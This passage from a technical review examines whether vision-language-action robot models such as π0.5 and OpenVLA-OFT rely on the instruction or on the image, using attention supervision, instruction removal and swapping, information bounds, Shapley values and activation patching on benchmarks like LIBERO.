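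Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and $p=0.3$, though they describe $p$ in one place as the probability of keeping a patch and in another as the proportion masked. A single step takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method is practical only for analysis after the fact. Blurring, like the mosaics of Shi and colleagues, preserves the rough position and colour of large objects, so it may underestimate how much the model relies on them.

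To compare the score with attention, they changed irrelevant parts of 1,000 episodes and measured how strongly changes in each explanation correlated with changes in π0.5's action. Under three kinds of change, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the new score, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention.

This comparison is weak evidence about the attention discussed so far, because it uses attention from the vision encoder, not from the action tokens. The encoder's attention describes how image patches attend to one another before the language model processes them, so it can't depend on the instruction or on what the action tokens attend to. The test also favours the new score, which is computed from changes in the action. A fairer test would hide the patches each method ranks highest and measure which set changes the action most.

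Zhang and colleagues then calculated how many of the highest-scoring patches lay in irrelevant areas such as walls, shadows and distracting objects. Tasks with more such patches had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77. They tried five cut-offs for "highest-scoring", and this was the strongest correlation. The data combine 18 tasks from training with 23 new ones. An unfamiliar task could both lower success and scatter the model's sensitivity, so this correlation has the same weakness as the one in failed episodes, even though the scores come from interventions.

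### Training attention to find the object

Instead of interpreting whatever attention a model develops, developers can train it to attend to the right object. Jia, Yang and colleagues, in *GuidedVLA*, did this with π0. They added a copy of the attention branch to its action decoder and gave some of the heads specific jobs. One group of heads learns to attend to the object that the robot must grasp or the place where it must put it. Image models mark these regions in the training videos, and people check the results. The training objective includes the penalty

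$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}}=-\log\sum_{j\in M}\bar a_j,
$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the attention that an action token gives to position $j$, averaged over these heads, and $M$ is the marked region. The penalty falls as more attention goes to the object. It is nearly a mirror image of the one that Pruthi and colleagues used to keep attention away from gender words.

Other heads learn to recognise the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing, and a third group can attend only to features from a depth model. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus.

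| Model | All perturbations | Camera viewpoint | Object layout | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68.2% | 62.3% | 69.6% | 63.1% |
| with object heads | 73.4% | 71.7% | 77.4% | 63.5% |
| with stage heads | 72.5% | 70.0% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| with depth heads | 71.7% | 68.1% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| with all three | 75.4% | 73.7% | 79.9% | 62.6% |

The object heads added 5.2 points, but the stage heads added 4.3 without supervision on where to attend. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra branch or from any additional training signal. Jia and colleagues also report that success rises with how well the heads perform their training tasks, but better training could improve both.

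Attention that was trained to fall on an object isn't necessarily a better explanation than attention that developed without such training. Attention to the butter is at least a finding about the model if it wasn't trained, but after training it mainly shows that the model met its training objective. The original attention branch remains in place and has no such objective, so the action could still depend on the background while the object heads attend to the butter. The object heads may also have learned which object is usually the target in each scene, without using the instruction.

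Training can still make attention easier to test by assigning particular heads a specific function. If a user asks for the milk instead of the butter, the object heads should shift their attention to the milk and the arm should reach for it. Blocking those heads should then stop the arm from finding the milk. If a model passed both tests, developers would have a good reason to trust its object heads as an explanation, which a heat map centred on the right object would not give them.

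## Changing the instruction or the scene

An engineer can test whether a robot relies on the instruction by asking for the milk instead of the butter and watching where the arm goes. Such tests measure reliance directly, without looking inside the network, but their results can be misleading, especially when researchers delete the instruction rather than replace it.

### Removing the instruction

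In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model twice on recordings of a humanoid robot working at a table, once with the instructions and once with them hidden. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the model succeeded in 47.8 per cent of episodes with instructions and 44.6 per cent without. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually tell the task from the image alone.

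This result is mainly about the data. It shows that a model can do almost as well from the picture alone, but the model trained with instructions may still have followed them. Testing this requires removing the instruction from a model that was trained with it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) both report this test on LIBERO. The table gives success rates without an instruction. With one, every model listed succeeded in at least 83 per cent of episodes.

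| Model and study | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Grant and colleagues) | 58.0% | 96.0% | 12.0% | – |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
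| π0.5 (Grant and colleagues) | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |
| X-VLA (Grant and colleagues) | 48.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 (Grant and colleagues) | – | 70.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| SmolVLA (Grant and colleagues) | – | 0.0% | – | – |

Without the instruction, all the models tested on LIBERO-Goal fail, because its ten tasks share one scene. On the other suites, the results depend heavily on the model. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction on LIBERO-Object, while SmolVLA never succeeds without it.

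OpenVLA-OFT's unchanged success shows only that the instruction is redundant there, because the model might follow the words when it has them and fall back on the scene when it doesn't. A large drop is also hard to interpret, because an empty instruction may be unlike anything in the training data. Without words, π0 reaches only 26.8 per cent success on LIBERO-Object, although the pictures contain enough information for 99.6 per cent. It may depend on what the words mean, or it may only need some sentence to be present. The drops in success without instructions in Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran are ambiguous in the same way.

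The two results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object also differ by 25 points. Grant and colleagues ran all 50 episodes of each task from the same starting arrangement, so their figure covers only ten arrangements.

### What ignoring the instruction costs in training

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derived a bound that helps explain why models can get away with this. Training a policy $\pi$ minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid v,\ell)$, where $a$ is the action, $v$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction. The lowest value this loss can reach is the conditional entropy $H(a\mid v,\ell)$, the uncertainty about the action that remains when the image and the instruction are known. A policy that never sees the instruction can reach $H(a\mid v)$ at best. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information of action and instruction, which we can also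 write from the instruction's side:

$$
I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v).
$$

The last step holds because the entropy of an instruction, which is a discrete text, can't be negative. If the image nearly determines the instruction, so that $H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, then

$$
H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\;H(a\mid v)\;\le\;H(a\mid v,\ell)+\varepsilon .
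$$

Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the best achievable loss by at most $\varepsilon$. This increase is zero if a scene always comes with the same instruction, and at most $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ if two instructions are equally likely.

Xu and colleagues assume that most frames determine the instruction, since a demonstration has many frames but only one instruction. This can hold even when several tasks share a scene. Suppose that ten tasks look identical for the first 20 of 200 frames, after which the arm's movement reveals the task. The uncertainty about the instruction is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats in those 20 frames and zero in the rest, or 0.23 on average. Training then penalizes a policy only slightly for ignoring the instruction, but such a policy starts on the right task only one time in ten.

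Lian and colleagues found a similar gap with two large collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. In the simulated tasks of SimplerEnv, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the same design with instructions had a success rate of 55.2 per cent. The researchers call the two losses comparable and attribute the failure to visual shortcuts that stop working in unfamiliar scenes. But 0.13 is about 60 per cent higher than 0.08, so the instructions did help in training, and the model may have failed partly because it wasn't told what to do.

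The bound shows that ignoring the instruction adds little to the loss, but not that a model will learn to ignore it. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, a policy that follows the instruction and one that ignores it can have the same loss. Lian and colleagues go further and argue that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction at all, and Xu and colleagues also conclude that training produces a policy that uses only vision.

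In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report an experiment that contradicts this stronger claim. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the image alone was enough to identify the instruction. When they gave the model an instruction that conflicted with the square, it still carried out the instruction in 92 per cent of episodes, against 93 per cent for a model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the model did the task matching the square only 7 to 8 per cent of the time, so it had never learned to use the square.

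Xie and Alanwar attribute this result to the pretrained model's existing ability to use instructions, which let it fit the data without learning a new cue. They trained one model with squares and one without, each for about 15,000 steps, so longer training might give a different result. The experiment still shows that predictable instructions don't necessarily make a model ignore language.

### Asking for a different task

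Replacing the instruction with another familiar one avoids the problem of blank inputs. In LIBERO, Xie and Alanwar swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, then checked which task the robot completed.

On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the task named in the new instruction in 97 per cent of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in at most 1 per cent and completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent. These results came from models trained separately on each suite, but a single model trained on all four suites performed nearly the same, completing the new task in 98 per cent of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 0 per cent on LIBERO-Object. The same network can therefore follow the instruction almost perfectly in one scene and ignore it in another, so a measure of its attention to language averaged over a benchmark could not describe both cases.

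π0.5 also obeyed 97 per cent of the swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the newly named task in 28 per cent of episodes, the usual one in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent. With gibberish or no instruction, it still completed the usual task in 62 to 72 per cent. A real sentence about another object thus disrupted the usual behaviour much more than a meaningless one did, which suggests that the meaning of the words mattered. Deleting the instruction couldn't have shown this.

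LIBERO-Goal is a fairly easy test of instruction following, because the model has practised all ten of its instructions in the same scene. For their benchmark LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues wrote instructions for 50 tasks that were possible in LIBERO's scenes but that the models had rarely or never practised there. They recorded whether the robot completed the task and whether the gripper touched the named object. The gripper can touch both the named object and the usual one in the same episode.

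| Model | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Completed named task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of these tasks involve objects the models never handled during fine-tuning, so low success could reflect a lack of skill. The robots often carried out the usual task instead, which is more telling than the low success. The task changes in LIBERO-PRO have a similar effect. Grant and colleagues report that success falls to about zero on every suite when the instructions are for untrained tasks.

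The studies disagree about how often π0.5 follows a new object name in LIBERO-Object scenes. The model touched the named object in 11.4 per cent of Fang and colleagues' episodes and went for it in 13.0 per cent of Jiang and colleagues' trials, but it completed the named task in 28 per cent of Xie and Alanwar's. The exact rate is uncertain because the studies used different instructions and possibly different trained versions of the model. All three rates are far below the 97 per cent on LIBERO-Goal.

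Fang and colleagues also developed CAG, which exaggerates the instruction's effect on the action. For π0.5, it raised the rate of touching the named object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent, and to 46.3 per cent when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the actions without the instruction. The instruction was therefore already shifting the action partly in the right direction, but too weakly. This doesn't hold in every scene. In "Seeing Is Not Reaching", Zhang and colleagues moved the objects and found that CAG reduced the number of correct reaches.

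### Paraphrases and missing words

A paraphrase should leave the action unchanged, so it tests a different aspect of reliance. On LIBERO-Goal, Xie and Alanwar's swapped instructions worked about as well when paraphrased, succeeding 97 per cent of the time with OpenVLA-OFT and 96 per cent with π0.5. The rates fell to 74 and 82 per cent when only the content words were kept, and to 67 and 77 per cent when random words were removed.

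A low score on the rewritten instructions in LIBERO-Plus is more informative than a high one, because a model can score well without using the words. π0 scored 63.1 per cent on them in Jia and colleagues' tests, while Fang and colleagues measured an average of 94.2 per cent on the original LIBERO. The two studies may have used different trained versions of π0, but the gap suggests that it is sensitive to wording, which is a kind of reliance on language, though not one that helps the user.

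### Moving and removing objects

Moving an object while keeping the instruction the same tests whether the model uses the image to find the object. Grant and colleagues report that the position changes in LIBERO-PRO lower π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the suite. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fall to zero.

These failures complicate the common conclusion that vision dominates in VLA models. A model can use the picture to recognise which training scene it is in, then move to where the object was in that scene. Such a model relies on vision to choose a movement but not to locate the object. In "Seeing Is Not Reaching", π0.5 mostly closed its gripper at the old place after the object was moved, which is consistent with this explanation.

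Fang and colleagues removed the usual target from some scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged over three models, the rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and the success rate rose from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. They conclude that the usual target had been drawing the arm away. That is plausible, but removing any object also leaves fewer things to grasp, so an arm that ignores the instruction would touch the named object more often by chance. Removing a different object from the same scenes would separate the two effects.

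They also plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials, which shows changes that a success rate would not. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With no instruction, most of them stayed there. With a new instruction, they spread over both the usual object and the named one, so the new instruction had an effect even in many of the trials that counted as failures.

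### Different prompts, same behaviour?

In an early abstract, Grant and colleagues made the strongest claim that models ignore language. The models' internal representations distinguished prompts with 99.3 per cent accuracy, yet success with empty prompts didn't differ significantly from success with correct ones. They concluded that the models read the instruction but don't use it.

The current version of the paper, which covers five VLA models and more than 420,000 episodes, no longer supports this as a general claim. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. Behaviour stayed nearly the same in only a few cases, such as OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object (100.0 against 96.0 per cent) and SmolVLA on the easy tasks in MetaWorld, another benchmark (85.0 against 82.0 per cent). Grant and colleagues now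 say that language matters when the scene leaves the goal open, although SmolVLA's complete failure on LIBERO-Object doesn't fit that rule well.

The figure of 99.3 per cent comes from π0.5's vision-language model, where a linear classifier identified the type of prompt. The paper's text extends the result to all the language-capable models, but its results table lists different tasks for the others, such as identifying the robot's task or predicting success. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the words enter the network in the vision-language model, where an empty prompt and a full sentence should be easy to tell apart even if the network doesn't use the difference.

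Two further tests in the paper suggest that π0.5 ignores what the words mean, but neither test establishes this. When told not to do a task, the model did it in 29 of 30 episodes. That is good evidence that it doesn't understand negation, but a model could miss the "not" and still use the object's name. In the other test, changing the object's name didn't significantly change the arm's final position. But the final position can't show which object the robot chose, because whichever object it picks up, it finishes at the basket in LIBERO-Object and at the plate in LIBERO-Spatial. The place where the gripper first closes would be a better measure.

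The null result on LIBERO-Goal is harder to dismiss, because its goals are in different places. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, by contrast, π0.5 followed 97 per cent of swapped instructions. Perhaps π0.5 recognises whole sentences from its training but fails when one noun in a familiar sentence is changed.

Grant and colleagues also replaced vectors inside the models. In one experiment, they gave π0.5 an empty prompt and overwrote its vision-language model's vectors with those from a successful run. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6.0 to 80.0 per cent, which they count as evidence that vision dominates. But the successful run had the correct instruction, which π0.5's image positions can attend to. The new vectors therefore contained information from the instruction as well as from images of an arm already carrying it out.

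A more precise experiment supports the opposite conclusion. It replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then restored only the vectors at the instruction's positions. π0.5 completed the intended LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes with the filler, 137 with the restored vectors and 139 with the true instruction. So the contents of those positions were enough to select the goal. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

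The paper's main experiment tests whether a model directs a robot arm to objects or to fixed places. Grant and colleagues recorded the vectors of π0.5's action tokens during one task and inserted them at every step of another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements resembled the first task more than the second. Inserting a random vector of the same length did not have this effect. On a real arm, they moved the first task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still went to the recorded place in all 50 trials.

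They infer that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote all 50 action positions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left almost nothing that could respond to the new scene, so even a policy that locates objects perfectly would have repeated its old movement. Without the replacement, the real arm went to the displaced object. The position changes in LIBERO-PRO are better evidence for memorised places, because they don't alter the network.

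### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can miss how inputs work together. If the picture and the instruction each suffice, removing either one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over combinations. For an input token $j$ among a set $N$ of $n$ tokens,

$$
\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big],
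$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when it sees only the tokens in $S$. The value is the average change from revealing token $j$, taken over every order in which the tokens could appear.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025) applies this to four vision-language models with a measure called MM-SHAP, which divides the sum of $|\phi_j|$ over the text tokens by the sum over all text tokens and image patches. The text's share was between 85 and 97 per cent when the models answered questions about photographs, and 1 to 30 percentage points lower when they explained their answers. Because $f$ is the probability of the model's own answer, MM-SHAP works even when that answer is wrong, unlike a measure based on a drop in accuracy.

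The result depends on how finely the image is divided. Four patches with values of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 add 0.4 to the image's total, even though their combined effect might be zero. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore choose the patch size so that image and text have similar numbers of tokens, which gives 36 patches for most of their samples.

To apply the method to robots, researchers would need to reduce the model's output to a single number, $f$. OpenVLA assigns probabilities to its action tokens, but OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 produce continuous actions, so for them $f$ could measure how close the new action is to the original. For π0.5, the starting noise would have to stay the same in every run. Researchers would also have to decide what to put in place of a hidden patch or word.

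Treating the whole image $I$ and the whole instruction $\ell$ as two tokens makes the calculation much cheaper, with only four runs:

$$
\phi_\ell=\tfrac12\big[f(I,\ell)-f(I,\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(\varnothing,\ell)-f(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big].
$$

Suppose, for example, that $f$ is the success rate and that the robot never succeeds without a picture. From Fang and colleagues' figures for OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction's share is then 45 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, where success falls from 97.9 to 10.0 per cent without the instruction, and 0.1 per cent on LIBERO-Object, where it falls from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent. Under this assumption the instruction's share cannot exceed half, because the instruction is useless without the picture. A share of 45 per cent therefore means that the robot depends almost completely on the instruction, not that the picture matters more.

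### Changes within an episode

A success rate gives one result per episode, but reliance can change from one moment to the next. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, measured this by predicting each action three times: with all inputs, with the image set to zero, and with the robot's state set to zero. If $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{state}}$ are the distances of the last two actions from the first, the image's relative effect is

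$$
R_{\text{img}}=\frac{E_{\text{img}}}{E_{\text{img}}+E_{\text{state}}}.
$$

In π0.5, this ratio rose and fell during LIBERO episodes and changed around when the gripper closed or opened. Part of the pattern may come from the gripper command itself, since a switch between open and closed can account for most of the distance between two actions.

The ratio also varied between models and environments. For X-VLA it was 29.6 per cent on LIBERO and 50.4 per cent on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. It was higher on CALVIN because the effect of the robot's state was much smaller there (0.60 against 1.59). The image's effect was also slightly smaller (0.61 against 0.67), so the higher ratio doesn't mean that X-VLA relied more on vision. Like an attention share, the ratio can change even when the effect of the input being studied doesn't.

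Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction fixed, so their results don't show when language matters. A completely black image is also unfamiliar to the model. They tried noise and average pixel values too, but only to see which version most improved the robot's success, not whether all three led to the same conclusions about reliance. Their procedure would also work for the instruction. Replacing "butter" with "milk" at each step, with the same image and starting noise, would show when the word affects the movement. Researchers could then compare the size of that effect at each step with the attention to the word.

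### Behaviour doesn't reveal the route

Even a perfect behavioural test shows only that the action depends on an input, not how the input reaches it. Shi and colleagues' knockouts suggest that when π0.5 obeys a swapped instruction on LIBERO-Goal, the instruction reaches the action by the mediated route. A model that used the direct route could do equally well on the same tests, although its action tokens might give the words far more attention.
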